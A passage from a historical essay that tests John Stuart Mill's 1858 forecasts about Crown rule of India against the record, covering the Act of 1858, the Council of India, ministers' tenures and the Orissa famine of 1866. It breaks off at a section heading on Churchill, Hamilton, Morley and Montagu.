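# Whether Crown rule of India after 1858 bore out John Stuart Mill's predictions

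## How was India governed from London before and after 1858?

The East India Company, a trading corporation founded in London in 1600, governed British India until 1858. In August of that year Parliament transferred its powers to a minister in the British cabinet, and the Crown ruled India through such a minister until independence in 1947. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of the Company's most senior officials at the time of the transfer, wrote much of its defence. He warned that the change would expose India to British party politics, to ministers who did not know the country and to interests that could influence them. Ministers had already had final authority over Indian policy since 1784, so less changed in 1858 than the phrase "from Company to Crown" suggests.

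### The double government

The Company became a territorial power in 1765, when it acquired the financial administration of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in eastern India. Within seven years it was asking ministers for a loan to save it from ruin. According to Courtenay Ilbert's legal digest, *Government of India*, Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773. In return, Parliament named the first governor-general in a statute and required the directors to send a secretary of state copies of all papers on civil and military affairs. In 1784 it placed the directors directly under a minister of the Crown. Ilbert thought that when any chartered company takes on sovereignty over a large territory, the state will probably soon have to answer for the company's finances and then control the company.

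Historians call the system that followed "double government". One half was the Court of Directors, the Company's elected board, which drafted instructions to India at East India House in the City of London. The shareholders elected twenty-four directors, who chose a chairman and deputy chairman each year, known together as the Chairs. After 1853 there were only eighteen directors, and the Crown nominated some of them. The other half was the Board of Control, a government department. It nominally had several commissioners, but only its President, the minister for India, mattered in practice. The Company had to give the Board a copy of every letter from India and submit every draft reply, which the Board could approve or rewrite. The Board could also order the directors to draft a despatch, as officials called these formal letters, on any subject it chose.

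Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of the Indian trade in 1813 and its remaining commerce in 1833, so by Mill's later years it no longer traded. *The Government of India* records that the Company kept its administrative and political powers and its right to make Indian appointments. It had in effect become a department of government with shareholders, whose dividend came out of Indian revenue.

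The Government of India, meaning the governor-general and his council at Calcutta, ran India from day to day, rather than either half of the government in London. Subordinate governors and councils sat at Madras and Bombay. In evidence to a House of Lords committee in 1852, reprinted in Mill's *Writings on India* (1990), Mill explained that London could seldom undo a major decision once officials in India had taken it. It could stop corrupt dealing, cancel improper appointments, control salaries and redress individual grievances. Otherwise, it was most useful when it criticised what the Government of India had done and laid down principles for the next occasion. The Government of India rarely waited for London's opinion on war and diplomacy, but it dealt with land revenue, courts and schools slowly enough for real consultation.

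### A despatch of 1836

Mill joined the Examiner's Office, which drafted most of the Company's despatches, in 1823. He was seventeen and started as a junior clerk under his father. By the summer of 1836 he was First Assistant to the Examiner, and in March 1856 he became Examiner, the second-ranking officer in the Company's London establishment. He kept a list of his drafts, which totalled 1,713 over thirty-five years. Nearly nine in ten concerned relations with the Indian princely states and the frontier.

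For example, in March 1835 the Government of India, under the governor-general Lord William Bentinck, decided to spend its education funds entirely on teaching English literature and science in English, and to withdraw its grants for Sanskrit and Arabic learning. Mill drafted a long reply opposing the decision. He did not object to English colleges for future government clerks, but he thought it unrealistic to expect most Indians to acquire Western knowledge in a foreign language. He argued that they would have to learn it in their own languages, from textbooks that only Indian scholars could write, and that the new policy was alienating those scholars. He wanted the stipends and translation grants restored.

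The Company's Secretary, James Cosmo Melvill, described to the Lords in 1852 the route that such a draft took:

1. A letter from India arrived with its bundle of supporting papers. The department concerned made an abstract and circulated it to the Chairs and to the committee of directors responsible for the subject.
2. The officer in charge consulted the Chairs, unless the matter was routine, and wrote a draft. If the Chairs agreed with it they initialled it.
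3. The draft went unofficially to the President of the Board, a stage known as "previous communication". He returned it with or without changes, and the Chairs decided which of his changes to accept.
4. The directors' committee kept the draft on its table for about a week, then debated it. The full Court usually took another week before its own debate, and any director who lost the vote could record a dissent with reasons.
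5. The draft went back to the Board, officially this time, with the papers and the dissents. The Board had two months to approve or alter it, and had to state its reasons for any alteration.
6. At least thirteen directors signed the final text. If they disliked the Board's changes they could first send a remonstrance, after which the Board's decision was final.

Mill's draft on education reached only the third step. Sir John Hobhouse, then President of the Board, rejected all of it in December 1836, and it never went to India.

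Mill told the Lords that such outright defeats were rare, and that the Board altered the principle and substance of a despatch less than once in a hundred times. This is weaker evidence of the directors' power than it looks, because he also conceded that the Chairs seldom sent up a draft they knew the President would oppose. The President's power to refuse a draft therefore influenced what was written before it reached him. Martin Moir, the archivist who introduces the volume, made several spot checks and found that the Board had changed most of Mill's drafts on the princely states, if only slightly. Moir thinks Mill's estimate is probably about right, but would reserve judgement until someone has gone through more of the files.

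On war, peace and diplomacy, the Board could write secret orders without a first draft from the directors. It sent them to India through the Secret Committee, which consisted of the two Chairs and one senior director. In the 1820s this committee still proposed drafts and discussed policy with the President. By 1856, when Mill became its clerk, it did little more than pass on the President's instructions. Mill's colleague John Kaye remarked that the President "was in reality the Secret Committee".

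The Company relied on all this in its petition to Parliament of early 1858, which Mill drafted. It argued that ministers already had "the deciding voice" and that the President of the Board must have ordered or sanctioned everything that had been done in India. The directors had an obvious motive for this argument, because it made ministers share the blame for the rebellion then under way. But it was legally correct, and Hobhouse's rejection of the education draft was an ordinary use of the power. The directors had the right to draft dispatches first, on most subjects, and to make the minister give reasons for overruling them. In 1858 Parliament replaced that check with a different one, but ministers had already been involved in governing India.

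### The rebellion and the three schemes

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. They had heard that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with animal fat, which would have defiled Hindu and Muslim soldiers. The mutiny spread across northern India, and in Oudh and some other districts it grew into a general revolt. British forces, with help from several Indian princes, took until 1858 to suppress it.

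The Company was already vulnerable. An Act of 1853 had left it in charge only in trust for the Crown, until Parliament should decide otherwise, where earlier Acts had renewed its powers for a fixed term of years. Both main parties now wanted it gone. They disagreed over who should advise the minister that replaced it, and Parliament considered three schemes in five months:

- Lord Palmerston's government proposed in February a President with a council of eight. The Crown would nominate all of them, for terms of eight years, from former directors and men who had served or lived in India. Palmerston fell from office on another question before the bill could pass.
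- Lord Derby's new government proposed a council of eighteen. The Crown would nominate nine. People with Indian service or Company stock would elect some of the others, and the parliamentary voters of large commercial cities such as Manchester and Liverpool would elect the rest. This bill had its first reading on 26 March, according to the minutes in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, and by the end of April the government had abandoned its main provisions as hopeless.
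- Lord Stanley, for the same government, introduced a third bill on 24 June, after the Commons had debated its principles as a series of separate resolutions. This one passed.

The Company's supporters won several concessions. The largest came at the end of June, when the Chairs, in a letter that Mill drafted, asked for the council to have a veto over spending Indian revenue. Somewhat to Moir's surprise, the government agreed to add clauses to protect that revenue.

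### The Act of 1858

Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India* received royal assent on 2 August 1858. It transferred the powers of both the Company and the Board of Control to a Secretary of State, who would sit in the cabinet and draw his salary from Indian revenue. It also set up a fifteen-member Council of India alongside him.

For the first Council, the Court of Directors elected seven members from among its present and former directors, and the Crown appointed eight. The Crown filled later vacancies in its own seats, and the Council elected members to the other seven. At least nine of the fifteen had to have served or lived in India for ten years. Those nine also had to have left India no more than ten years before their appointment, with an exception for certain former Company men. Members received £1,200 a year and could not sit in Parliament. They held office during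 good behaviour, which in practice meant for life, and the Crown could remove a member only if both Houses asked it to. According to Hansard, one speaker in the Commons thought fifteen members too many and predicted that at least half the places would be sinecures.

The Council's powers depended on the kind of business:

| Business | What the Secretary of State had to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary orders to India | Put the order to a Council meeting, or leave it in the Council room for seven days. He could overrule a majority if he recorded his reasons. |
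| Spending Indian revenue, borrowing, contracts, certain senior appointments | Obtain a majority of votes at a Council meeting. |
| Urgent orders | Send the order at once, record why it was urgent, and notify the members. |
| Secret orders, of the kind that once went through the Secret Committee | Nothing. He needed neither to consult the Council nor to inform it. |

The exceptions for urgent and secret business did not apply to any order that needed a majority vote. Parliament let the minister keep his old freedom over war and diplomacy but gave the Council power over spending. It left unclear what would happen when a secret order led to an expensive war. A separate clause restricted the use of Indian revenue for campaigns beyond the frontier.

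Executive power stayed in India. The Crown now appointed the governor-general, who also took the title of viceroy, and the governors of Madras and Bombay. The Secretary of State chose most members of the viceroy's council, with the consent of a majority of his own Council in London. Parliament let the authorities in India go on making the appointments they had always made, and it kept the competitive examination for the Indian civil service that the Act of 1853 had introduced.

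### The same despatch under the Crown

If the dispute over Indian education had arisen in 1860, the letter from Calcutta would have gone to the Secretary of State. An official in his department, the India Office, which Parliament formed from the merged staffs of East India House and the Board, would have written the reply under his direction. The Secretary of State would have chosen which committee of the Council, if any, should look at it. He could then have brought it to the weekly meeting, where five members made a quorum and his decision settled any disagreement, or left it for a week in the Council room, where any member could have read it and entered an objection in the minute book. He alone would have signed the reply, instead of thirteen directors.

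After 1858, a minister who shared Hobhouse's opinion would have had an easier time than Hobhouse did. He could have told his officials at the outset what to write, and no independent body would have presented him with a finished argument for the other side. A minister who shared Mill's opinion would have faced an obstacle that did not exist in 1836. Restoring the scholars' stipends meant spending Indian revenue, which, on the wording of the Act, required a majority of the Council. This power to block spending gave the Council no means of making a minister act.

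Moir wonders whether contemporaries saw much structural difference between a President working with a Court of Directors and a Secretary of State working with a Council. Mill did see a difference. He told his friend Henry Chapman in July 1858 that the change was "much for the worse", even though the Company had got nearly all its principles into the new constitution. He refused a seat on the Council and retired on a pension of £1,500 a year.

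The later dates that matter most are these:

- **1858:** In September the Company gives up the government of India, and in November a royal proclamation announces Crown rule there. Lord Canning, the governor-general, becomes the first viceroy.
- **1868–70:** New telegraph cables connect London with India, and the Suez Canal opens in 1869. In Melvill's day a reply that reached India within six months counted as quick. London can now send orders before the Government of India has acted.
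- **1919:** Parliament loosens London's supervision and gives more authority to legislatures in India.
- **1935:** A second Government of India Act extends the process. When it takes effect in 1937 a smaller group of advisers replaces the Council of India.
- **1947:** India and Pakistan become independent, and the British government closes the India Office.

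## What exactly did Mill predict, and what would count against him?

Mill made his predictions while arguing a case, and he gave no dates and almost no numbers. Most are in papers he wrote between January and June 1858, while Parliament was deciding the Company's future: the Petition, a report to the shareholders in April, five anonymous pamphlets, and a letter to the minister in June. According to Moir (1990), in *Mill on India*, the Company approved the Petition by 20 January, before it had seen the government's plan. Three years later, when he had retired and the new system was running, Mill made much the same case under his own name in *Considerations on Representative Government*.

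Four forecasts recur in these papers:

- **The ignorance forecast:** the minister would not know India, or stay long enough to learn.
- **The party forecast:** British party politics would enter Indian policy and appointments.
- **The interests forecast:** private and sectional British interests would work on the minister through ill-informed opinion.
- **The council forecast:** a weak advisory council would hide the minister's responsibility and not check him.

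Mill proposed no tests for any of them. Those suggested below are inferences from his reasons.

Any test of Mill's prediction has to compare Crown rule with the period before it, because the President of the Board of Control, like the later Secretary of State, was a party politician with the final say. If such men governed India tolerably before 1858, their ignorance and party ties cannot on their own explain bad government afterwards. Mill's answer was that the directors wrote the first draft and recorded their reasons, so an ignorant President usually approved the work of people who knew the country. He therefore predicted that the same sort of minister would do more harm once he no longer had to start from the directors' draft.

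### Why he expected a minister to fail

Mill argued that the English public could restrain its own government because people knew and cared about their own affairs. They complained in the press, in petitions and at meetings, often early enough to stop a bad measure from taking effect. But he argued that the public would hear of a measure for India only after the minister had acted, would not see the papers until long afterwards, and would mostly not care. Parliament had the same weaknesses, so a minister who answered only to Parliament would be almost free to act as he liked.

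In 1861 Mill turned this into a general principle that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, but responsibility to anyone else "is as likely to produce evil as good". He allowed that the second kind had one use, since a minister who has to defend himself in public may meet one or two critics who understand the subject.

Mill drew his evidence from the colonies, which ministers had governed under Parliament's sole control. They had lost the American colonies, and complaints about the rest died down only when Britain let the important ones govern themselves. Mill ruled out self-government for India. As Moir explains, he thought centuries of despotism had left Indians too passive for representative government, though he expected them to take over the administration eventually.

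Mill was comparing two kinds of foreign rule and never asked how either would compare with Indians governing themselves, which limits what can count as evidence for him. British withdrawal in 1947 does not confirm his forecasts, since he expected British rule to end some day even if it went well. He did imagine posterity finding, after two or three generations, that the theory behind the Company's government was "the only remaining fruit of our ascendancy in India", but he presented this as a disgrace that Britain might still avoid.

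### The ignorance forecast

Mill's most exact version of this forecast, in one of the pamphlets, was that the minister would usually be "altogether ignorant of it when first appointed, and changed every two or three years". The predicted turnover is the closest he came to a number in any of the forecasts, and the easiest to check. He reasoned that parties choose ministers for their rank or their skill in debate. Once in office, a minister would treat India as one of his smallest concerns, because how well he governed it would make little difference to his party's hold on power.

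The first evidence to check is therefore the list of Secretaries of State. If most of them had worked in India, or if they typically stayed in office for much longer than three years, Mill was wrong. If they were inexperienced and soon replaced, he was right about the ministers, but showing that they did the damage he predicted also requires examples of decisions that better-informed officials opposed and that the minister's ignorance helps to explain. Mill also feared that policy would change with every minister, so a series of inexperienced ministers who served briefly but all continued the same policy would count against that part of his forecast.

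Mill predicted that ministers would generally be ignorant of India, but Lord Ellenborough, President of the Board in the spring of 1858, had been governor-general there and plainly knew the country. Mill replied that this was still only one man's knowledge and, "if implicitly trusted, even dangerous". This is a reasonable point about experts, but if Mill can object to knowledgeable ministers as well as ignorant ones, no minister's career could ever prove him wrong. It is fairer to judge him on his general prediction of ignorance and to treat his worry about overconfident experts separately.

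### The party forecast

Mill's prediction about party influence covers appointments as well as policy. In the Petition, he praised the "happy independence of Parliamentary and party influence" with which the Company had filled Indian offices. He thought the Company had this independence because its directors did not need to win votes in Parliament. He conceded that many first appointments went to relatives of men who had served in India, but he saw no harm in this because it had nothing to do with party.

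By 1861 he was more alarmed. He thought that if ministers and viceroys ever opened the senior posts to men who had not worked their way up, the posts would go to "Scotch cousins and adventurers" who wanted to make money quickly and go home. He believed the decline of the British empire in India would begin on the day people thought such appointments safe. He also saw a less obvious danger, that young men from influential families might pass the entrance examination honestly and then rise faster than their colleagues because the viceroy came from the same circle. He thought no general measure could cure this under the new system.

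Mill expected Parliament to ignore India most of the time. When it did take up an Indian question, it would often do so "from party motives, as the means of injuring a Minister". He thought the uproar of May 1858 over Ellenborough's censure of Lord Canning, the governor-general, had already shown this.

Appointments are easier to judge than policy. If posts that called for Indian experience went to party supporters who had none, or if viceroys changed with each change of government in London, Mill was right. A service that kept promoting trained men on merit would count heavily against him. A good record would be partly due to the safeguards that Parliament had kept for appointments, but Mill knew about them in 1861 and still expected bad appointments.

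Parliamentary behaviour is harder to use as a test, because Mill predicted both neglect and partisan attack. Both an empty chamber and a full one voting on party lines would fit his forecast. Regular, informed attention from members of both parties would count against him, as would votes on India that split the parties internally.

### The interests forecast

In the Petition, Mill warned that the minister would be "exposed to perpetual solicitations from individuals and bodies". Some would know nothing about India, and others would know just enough to mislead those who knew less. Public opinion would not protect the minister, because an uninformed public follows whoever tries hardest to influence it, and such people usually have something to gain.

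The pamphlet *Observations on the Proposed Council of India* has the fullest account of how the pressure would work:

1. A minister dreads a hostile debate in the House of Commons, and anyone with influence over a few good speakers can threaten him with one.
2. The easiest way to avoid the debate is to concede what they want.
3. The effects in India take years to appear, and by then another minister is in office and nobody remembers who was responsible.
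4. The Indians who bear the cost have nobody in the Commons to threaten a debate for them.

Mill concluded that "it is always the people of India who will be sacrificed". He added that a principled minister might resist, but would do so in spite of his responsibility to Parliament. He also claimed that improvement had stopped in several recent cases where a minister had taken over the duties of an independent board, but he did not name them.

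In 1861 Mill named the groups he expected to apply the pressure. The first was British settlers in India, who had friends at home, access to newspapers and a common language with the public. He thought they were the people who most needed restraint. He said rich Indians could also find advocates in London, while the poor majority could not. His examples were deposed rulers, and landholders who wanted the state to give up its claim to rent from their land.

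Mill did not single out British manufacturers. Even when he attacked the plan to let the voters of five great towns choose members of the Council, he objected that these voters were ill-educated and would be managing other people's affairs, and did not mention what their towns sold to India. A concession to manufacturers would still fit his account of how pressure worked, but he would deserve less credit for foreseeing it than for foreseeing a concession to the settlers.

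The strongest evidence for this forecast would be a case in which a British group pressed for a policy, officials responsible for India objected on the record, and the minister gave way to avoid trouble in Parliament. Finding a policy that suited some British interest is not enough, because the minister might have believed in it anyway, as many Victorian politicians believed in free trade, or the Government of India might have wanted it too. A long run of cases in which ministers refused such pressure, even though refusing harmed them politically, would refute Mill, but a single refusal would not, given what he said about principled ministers.

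### The council forecast

Mill wrote in the Petition that any body attached to the minister "which is not a check, will be a screen". He thought a sham council worse than none, because when a policy came under attack the minister could say that distinguished men with long Indian careers had supported it, even if he had decided everything before he asked them. A minister advised only by his clerks could not use this defence, because the public would never have heard of them.

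He also predicted that if such a council's only job was to find fault with decisions already taken, its members would feel they were a nuisance and gradually stop objecting. The seats would attract men willing to let their duties become nominal.

The obvious test is the Council's minutes, which should show how often members dissented, whether dissents became rarer, and how often the minister changed his mind. Debates in Parliament should show whether ministers used the Council's name to defend measures that it had opposed or never shaped. The forecast would be wrong if the Council repeatedly stopped a determined minister. It would also be wrong if the Council was so obscure that no minister bothered to hide behind it, a possibility Mill overlooked when he said that it must be either a check or a screen.

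A lack of recorded dissent could mean either that the members had given up or that the minister avoided proposing what they would oppose, as the Company's Chairs had once avoided sending the President drafts he would reject.

### The conditions Mill set, and what he got

Mill said without qualification that ministers would generally be ignorant of India, that they would soon leave office, and that interested people would put pressure on them. But in 1858 he thought a council with enough weight could be "a substantial barrier" against ignorance and self-interest, so he did not say that bad government must follow. He set out in some detail what such a council would need. His prediction about party influence was also partly conditional. In the Petition he could not see how appointments would stay free of party if the minister nominated the entire Council, and Parliament did not give the minister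 that power.

The first five conditions below come from the Petition. Mill put the other four in the June letter to Lord Stanley.

| Mill's condition | The Act of 1858 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of members who do not owe their seats to the minister | Seven of fifteen, though the minister could dismiss none of the fifteen | Nearly |
| The Council drafts despatches and the minister approves or alters them | The minister controls the drafting and the Council comments | No |
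| The Council appoints and controls the office staff | The minister makes appointments "in Council", where his own decision prevails | In form only |
| The minister gives written reasons when he overrules the Council | Required if a majority records its objections, but not for secret orders | Mostly |
| At least as many members as the Court of Directors, which had eighteen | Fifteen | Nearly |
| A veto on spending | A majority vote needed for any grant of Indian revenue | Yes |
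| Regular meetings | At least one a week | Yes |
| Two-thirds of members with ten years in India | Nine of fifteen | Nearly |
| Advice on secret business | None, unless the minister chose to ask | No |

The conditions that were only narrowly missed give Mill little excuse. His position on the councillors' independence changed during the year. In the Petition he thought it "seriously objectionable" to appoint councillors for life, because nobody could then correct a bad choice. By the time he wrote *Observations on the Proposed Council of India*, he wanted Crown nominees to be safe from dismissal. In the June letter he accepted that secure tenure, with the minister filling only some of the seats, met the conditions of good government "to a considerable extent". He could hardly have blamed a later failure on the Crown filling eight seats instead of seven.

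Mill thought it mattered who did the drafting, because people work harder at a problem when they have to propose an answer than when they only have to agree to one. He also thought that a minister who had the first word as well as the last "has all the powers which are of any practical moment". By June he was asking for less. He wanted the minister in London to work as the governor-general did in India, who discussed all ordinary business with his council and usually followed the majority, but could overrule it if he recorded his reasons.

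Parliament went only part of the way, since it let the minister leave an order in the Council room instead of bringing it to a meeting. Mill had attacked this procedure in April because it forced a member who disagreed to come forward as the minister's opponent.

Mill's theory implied that the Council would probably decline into a screen for ministers, even though he had won most of his other points. If it proved a real obstacle to them, he was wrong about which power mattered most. Its strength would probably have come from the veto on spending, which he requested only in June, in one paragraph of a long letter, and partly because an earlier bill had included something like it.

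Mill's defenders cannot easily argue that Parliament ignored his advice, since he conceded in his letter to Chapman that it had not. In 1861 he made no allowance for the Council. He wrote that of the rulers the English might give India, "they can scarcely give it a worse one than an English Cabinet Minister", who would be thinking about English politics and would seldom stay long enough to take an intelligent interest in anything else. He regretted the loss of an "intermediate" body between the minister and India, as if the new Council did not count as one, and feared that both countries would pay "a severe penalty". The 1861 version is the fairest one to hold him to, because he wrote it knowing the terms of the Act and attached no conditions.

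### The fear of religious alarm

Mill made one further prediction, which can be checked against the Crown's first months. He argued in the Petition that most Indians thought of British rule as the Company's rule. If they saw ministers abolish the Company's rule during a rebellion, while British troops arrived in large numbers and English newspapers complained that the Company had been too considerate towards Indians, they would conclude that the new government meant to interfere with their customs and religions. He warned that any serious fear of that kind would probably lead before long to "a general rising throughout India", and he asked Parliament at least to delay the change.

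Parliament did not wait, but the Crown quickly addressed the fear. In the Proclamation of 1 November 1858, Queen Victoria affirmed her Christian faith but disclaimed "the right and the desire" to impose it on her Indian subjects. She also promised to respect the rights and dignity of the Indian princes. The Illustrated London News' *Proclamation of the Queen's rule in India* reported on 1 January 1859 that the Proclamation had been read in nearly every district.

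No general rising followed, but how ordinary people received the Proclamation is much harder to establish. The London Gazette printed loyal addresses to the Queen, including one from a group who had heard the news by the Indian mail, and so were probably living abroad. They wrote that the Proclamation "far exceeds our utmost expectations". The issue of 18 January 1859 has others from Poona and Calcutta, congratulating her on taking over the government. The signatories had the standing and the English to address a monarch, and people don't usually express misgivings in a loyal address, so these are poor evidence of the mood in the villages.

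Mill's prediction therefore failed, though the warning behind it may have been sound. He had said that fear of religious interference would cause a revolt, but the Queen publicly promised to continue the Company's policy of leaving religion alone. The outcome does count against his stronger suggestion that abolishing the Company would itself convince Indians that an attack on their religions was coming. Either they did not draw that conclusion or the Queen's proclamation was enough to calm them.

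A promise is also different from a policy, and Milestone Documents' *Queen Victoria Proclamation about India* treats the proclamation as essentially diplomatic. Mill was still worried in 1861, when he reported a general demand in England that India's government schools teach the Bible to pupils who wanted it or whose parents did. He thought Indian parents would never believe the lessons were really optional. A minister giving in to that demand would have been good evidence for the interests forecast, because the pressure came from well-meaning people in Britain who did not understand how Indians would take it.

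### The advocate and the pensioner

Mill wrote the papers of 1858 on the Company's instructions. The Victorian Web, in a short note on the Petition, asks whether its author was speaking for himself or as an official trying to save his employer. The question is fair, because Mill wrote as an advocate would when he claimed in the Petition that the Company's government was among the purest in intention and most beneficent in act "ever known among mankind". Moir records that in August 1858 the directors gave Mill five hundred guineas and thanked him particularly for his help during the debates in Parliament.

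Mill's 1861 chapter is good evidence that he had meant what he wrote earlier. By then the Company no longer governed anything, his pension did not depend on defending it, and he had turned down a place in the new system. He also wrote more candidly, admitting that the Company had promoted even its least competent officers if they stayed long enough, and that really good government was impossible when one people ruled another. His opinion of ministers had not improved.

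Mill's predictions could be sincere and still wrong. He had spent thirty-five years in the East India Company and knew Crown administration only from outside. When the Lords committee asked him in 1852 how the Crown's own offices conducted their business, he replied that he had "no practical acquaintance with it". He based his low expectations of a ministerial department for India on theory, on the history of the colonies, and on what he had seen of Presidents of the Board of Control through the Company's correspondence with them.

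Mill's forecasts also differ in how much they depended on the Company's troubles in 1858. He had distrusted the settlers since at least 1838, when he argued in a memorandum that British residents in the Indian countryside should answer to the Company's courts, as Indians did, because settlers were "naturally inclined to despise the natives" and wanted to become a privileged caste. The Company's survival was not at stake then, so the interests forecast looks like a settled conviction. He worked out the council forecast during a few months of bargaining over three bills, when it was useful to the directors, and did not return to it in 1861.

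## Did the ministers know India, and did they stay long enough to learn?

Mill correctly predicted that ministers would be "changed every two or three years". Between August 1858 and August 1947, twenty-seven men served as Secretary of State for India, in 33 separate terms. The average term was 2.7 years and the median about two years and two months. But Presidents of the Board of Control had been replaced just as often, so the transfer of 1858 did not cause the turnover.

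### The turnover before and after 1858

| | Presidents of the Board, 1784–1858 | Secretaries of State, 1858–1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 30 | 33 |
| Men | 24 | 27 |
| Average term | 2.5 years | 2.7 years |
| Median term | About 2 years 2 months | About 2 years 2 months |
| Longest | Henry Dundas, 7 years 10 months | Lord George Hamilton, 8 years 3 months |
| Shortest | Fox Maule, 16 days | John Morley's second term, 11 weeks |
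| Terms of more than three years | 11 | 12 |
| Share of the period those terms covered | About 73% | About 70% |

Morley served for eleven weeks in 1911, when he stood in for Lord Crewe. If Crewe's two terms count as one, the average tenure under the Crown rises to 2.9 years and the median stays the same.

Sixteen of the earlier terms fell wholly or partly within Mill's thirty-five years at East India House, so when he forecast rapid turnover he was mostly describing what he had already seen.

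The averages also make the office look more unstable than it usually was. Short terms clustered when governments were falling, as in 1866–67 and 1885–86. For about 62 of the 89 years of Crown rule, India had a minister who stayed more than three years, long enough for a willing minister to learn a good deal.

### What they knew when they arrived

Few ministers knew much about India when they took office. Seven of the twenty-seven had already held a ministerial post dealing with India: Lord Stanley and Sir Charles Wood as Presidents of the Board, and Earl de Grey, Lord Kimberley, Hamilton, Edwin Montagu and Lord Listowel as junior ministers at the India Office. Only Lord Zetland had governed in India, as governor of Bengal from 1917 to 1922. Leo Amery was born in India but left as a small child. None had made a career in the Indian civil service.

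Five men returned for a second or third term and already knew the office, but 19 of the 33 terms began with a minister who had never held office in India or in a department that dealt with it. The Board's Presidents had been little better prepared. Only two of the twenty-four had governed in India before taking the post. Lord Buckinghamshire had been governor of Madras, and Lord Ellenborough had been governor-general before his last term as President.

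The ministers did become more formidable. Dodwell (1925), in *A Sketch of the History of India*, calls the average President a mediocrity and contrasts him with Secretaries of State such as the Duke of Argyll, Lord Salisbury, Lord Hartington, Lord Randolph Churchill and Morley. Mill had expected parties to treat India as a minor concern, but they often gave it to some of their strongest men. By Mill's own reasoning this had a drawback, because a minister with more weight in the cabinet could impose his opinions on India more easily, whether or not he knew anything about it.

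### Sir Charles Wood

Wood is the best example of a minister who learned. According to *Sir Charles Wood's Indian Policy, 1853-1866* (Moore, 1964), he took over the Board of Control at the start of 1853 with "a virtually complete ignorance of Indian conditions". He wrote at length to the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, and had his secretary, Thomas Baring, summarise past policies and current opinion. He questioned retired judges, engineers, missionaries and journalists, and heard the views of the Company's staff. Within about two years he had reorganised the Court of Directors, opened the civil service to competition, issued a major despatch on education and approved plans for railways.

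In 1855, during the Crimean War, the prime minister moved Wood to the Admiralty. Wood had wanted to stay at the Board of Control and look after his reforms, and he later found many of them unfinished. He returned to Indian affairs as Secretary of State in June 1859, turned down the War Office in 1861 so that he could carry on, and served for more than six and a half years.

Wood's career contradicts Mill's remark of 1861 that a cabinet minister would seldom stay long enough to take an intelligent interest in India. But Wood owed much of this to luck. He had trained under the old system, partly with the Company's officials, and his party happened to return to power and stay there. Most of his successors had to learn on the job.

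Wood's knowledge of India gave him the confidence to overrule people who knew it better than he did. He abolished the separate European army in India against the wishes of both his Council and Lord Canning, the viceroy. Moore thinks Wood protected Indians from exploitation, including by British planters, because he used his full authority. But Wood also put off irrigation works he favoured because he had not found new revenue to pay for them, and his belief in self-help and limited government weakened his plans for schools and railways. A minister who knew more about India could easily have repeated these failures, because they came from finance and doctrine.

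### Four ministers and a famine

Wood resigned in February 1866, and De Grey replaced him for four months. Lord Cranborne, later prime minister as Lord Salisbury, followed in July, and Sir Stafford Northcote took over in March 1867. The office changed hands three times in thirteen months, during a famine in Orissa, then part of Bengal. Members of Parliament put the deaths at about 750,000, and later estimates are a million or more.

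The rains and the rice crop had failed in the autumn of 1865. Hansard's *Motion for an Address*, the record of a Commons debate in the summer of 1867, sets out what went wrong afterwards:

1. Local officials and merchants warned in October and November that people would starve. The Board of Revenue at Calcutta, which supervised the district officials, decided not to interfere with the grain trade and to rely on private charity for relief.
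2. On 31 January 1866 T. E. Ravenshaw, the commissioner in charge of Orissa, telegraphed for rice. Calcutta refused the next day, on the ground that traders would bring it if prices made the journey worthwhile.
3. Sir Cecil Beadon, the lieutenant-governor of Bengal, toured Orissa in February and reported no famine. Sir John Lawrence, the viceroy, had been inclined to import rice, but gave way to Beadon and to his own council.
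4. From the end of February the changing winds made it steadily harder to land cargo on the coast. The authorities did not begin importing rice in earnest until June, and proper relief reached the interior only in September.

Wood was still in office when officials in Calcutta refused to send rice, the decision that did most of the damage. He was the best-informed Secretary of State India had yet had, but he did not prevent it. Henry Seymour, who opened the debate, claimed that the government in London had approved the Board of Revenue's principles. De Grey took office about two weeks before the sea route began to close. The quick succession of ministers therefore cannot have caused the original failure.

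Cranborne is harder to excuse. On 26 July, three weeks after he took office, he told the Commons that he could not give "anything like an exact account" of the relief measures, according to Hansard. He said an official report was on its way and the government had made the greatest efforts. The India Office Records catalogue entry for *Distress prevailing in Orissa and some of the Districts of Bengal* dates the letter from India to 16 June and London's reply to 16 August. Seymour thought the famine peaked in the second week of August, so an urgent order in July might still have saved lives, although rice took sixteen days to get from the port to the town of Cuttack.

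People were slow to grasp the scale of the disaster. On 27 October The Spectator's *The Catastrophe in Bengal* said that a telegram reporting the death of half the population "must be a lie". That autumn, newspapers reported that Lawrence had asked London for a public subscription and that Cranborne had refused. Cranborne was said to have replied that a government with £47 million a year should spend its own revenue on saving lives. Smollett, an MP who described the exchange to the Commons, thought the answer right but too late. Sir James Fergusson, who had served at the India Office, objected that Lawrence had offered Beadon money throughout.

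Cranborne also ordered an inquiry, but he left office in March 1867, before it reported. The Commons was still waiting for its findings in April, according to Hansard. Northcote therefore had to write the despatch on the conduct of officials during a famine that was mostly over before he became minister. By then Beadon had left Bengal, and Northcote told the House that he might otherwise have had to recall him. Rapid turnover did harm here, because nobody who had been minister during the famine was still in the post to answer for it. In 1874 a speaker in the Lords, quoted in Hansard, recalled the seals of office passing from Wood to Cranborne and left out de Grey.

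In the 1867 debate, Cranborne blamed Beadon, the Board of Revenue and the viceroy's council, and said that many English officials felt less sympathy for Indians than for their own race, but he did not discuss his own part. Historians often quote his later private admission that he did nothing for two months and could not feel free of all blame. The admission fits the dates, and his July statement reads like a new minister repeating what his department had told him.

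Experienced men had failed too. Beadon had spent thirty-three years in India, and Lawrence was among the most experienced men ever to become viceroy. Cranborne divided the witnesses before the inquiry into three groups: the Indians, who had never doubted that famine was coming; the merchants, missionaries and irrigation engineers, who had realised it more slowly; and the officials, who, with a few exceptions, had walked "in a dream". In November 1866 the Spectator argued that Lord Napier, the governor of Madras and the kind of "ignorant English Peer" whom Indian officials looked down on, would have saved far more lives in Orissa than the experienced man in charge of Bengal.

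Mill had assumed that men with long Indian careers would supply the knowledge the minister lacked. In Orissa, the people with useful knowledge were those on the spot, such as Barlow, a district officer who in November 1865 had recommended importing rice. His superiors, who had far more authority, knew far less about the district. Mill was member for Westminster by 1867 and could hear this criticism in the Commons. Seymour and Cranborne both said that Bengal officials had misused his writings on political economy to justify doing nothing. When Seymour explained that Mill's principles required a government to step in where no trader would, Mill called out "Hear, hear!"

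### Churchill, Hamilton, Morley and Montagu

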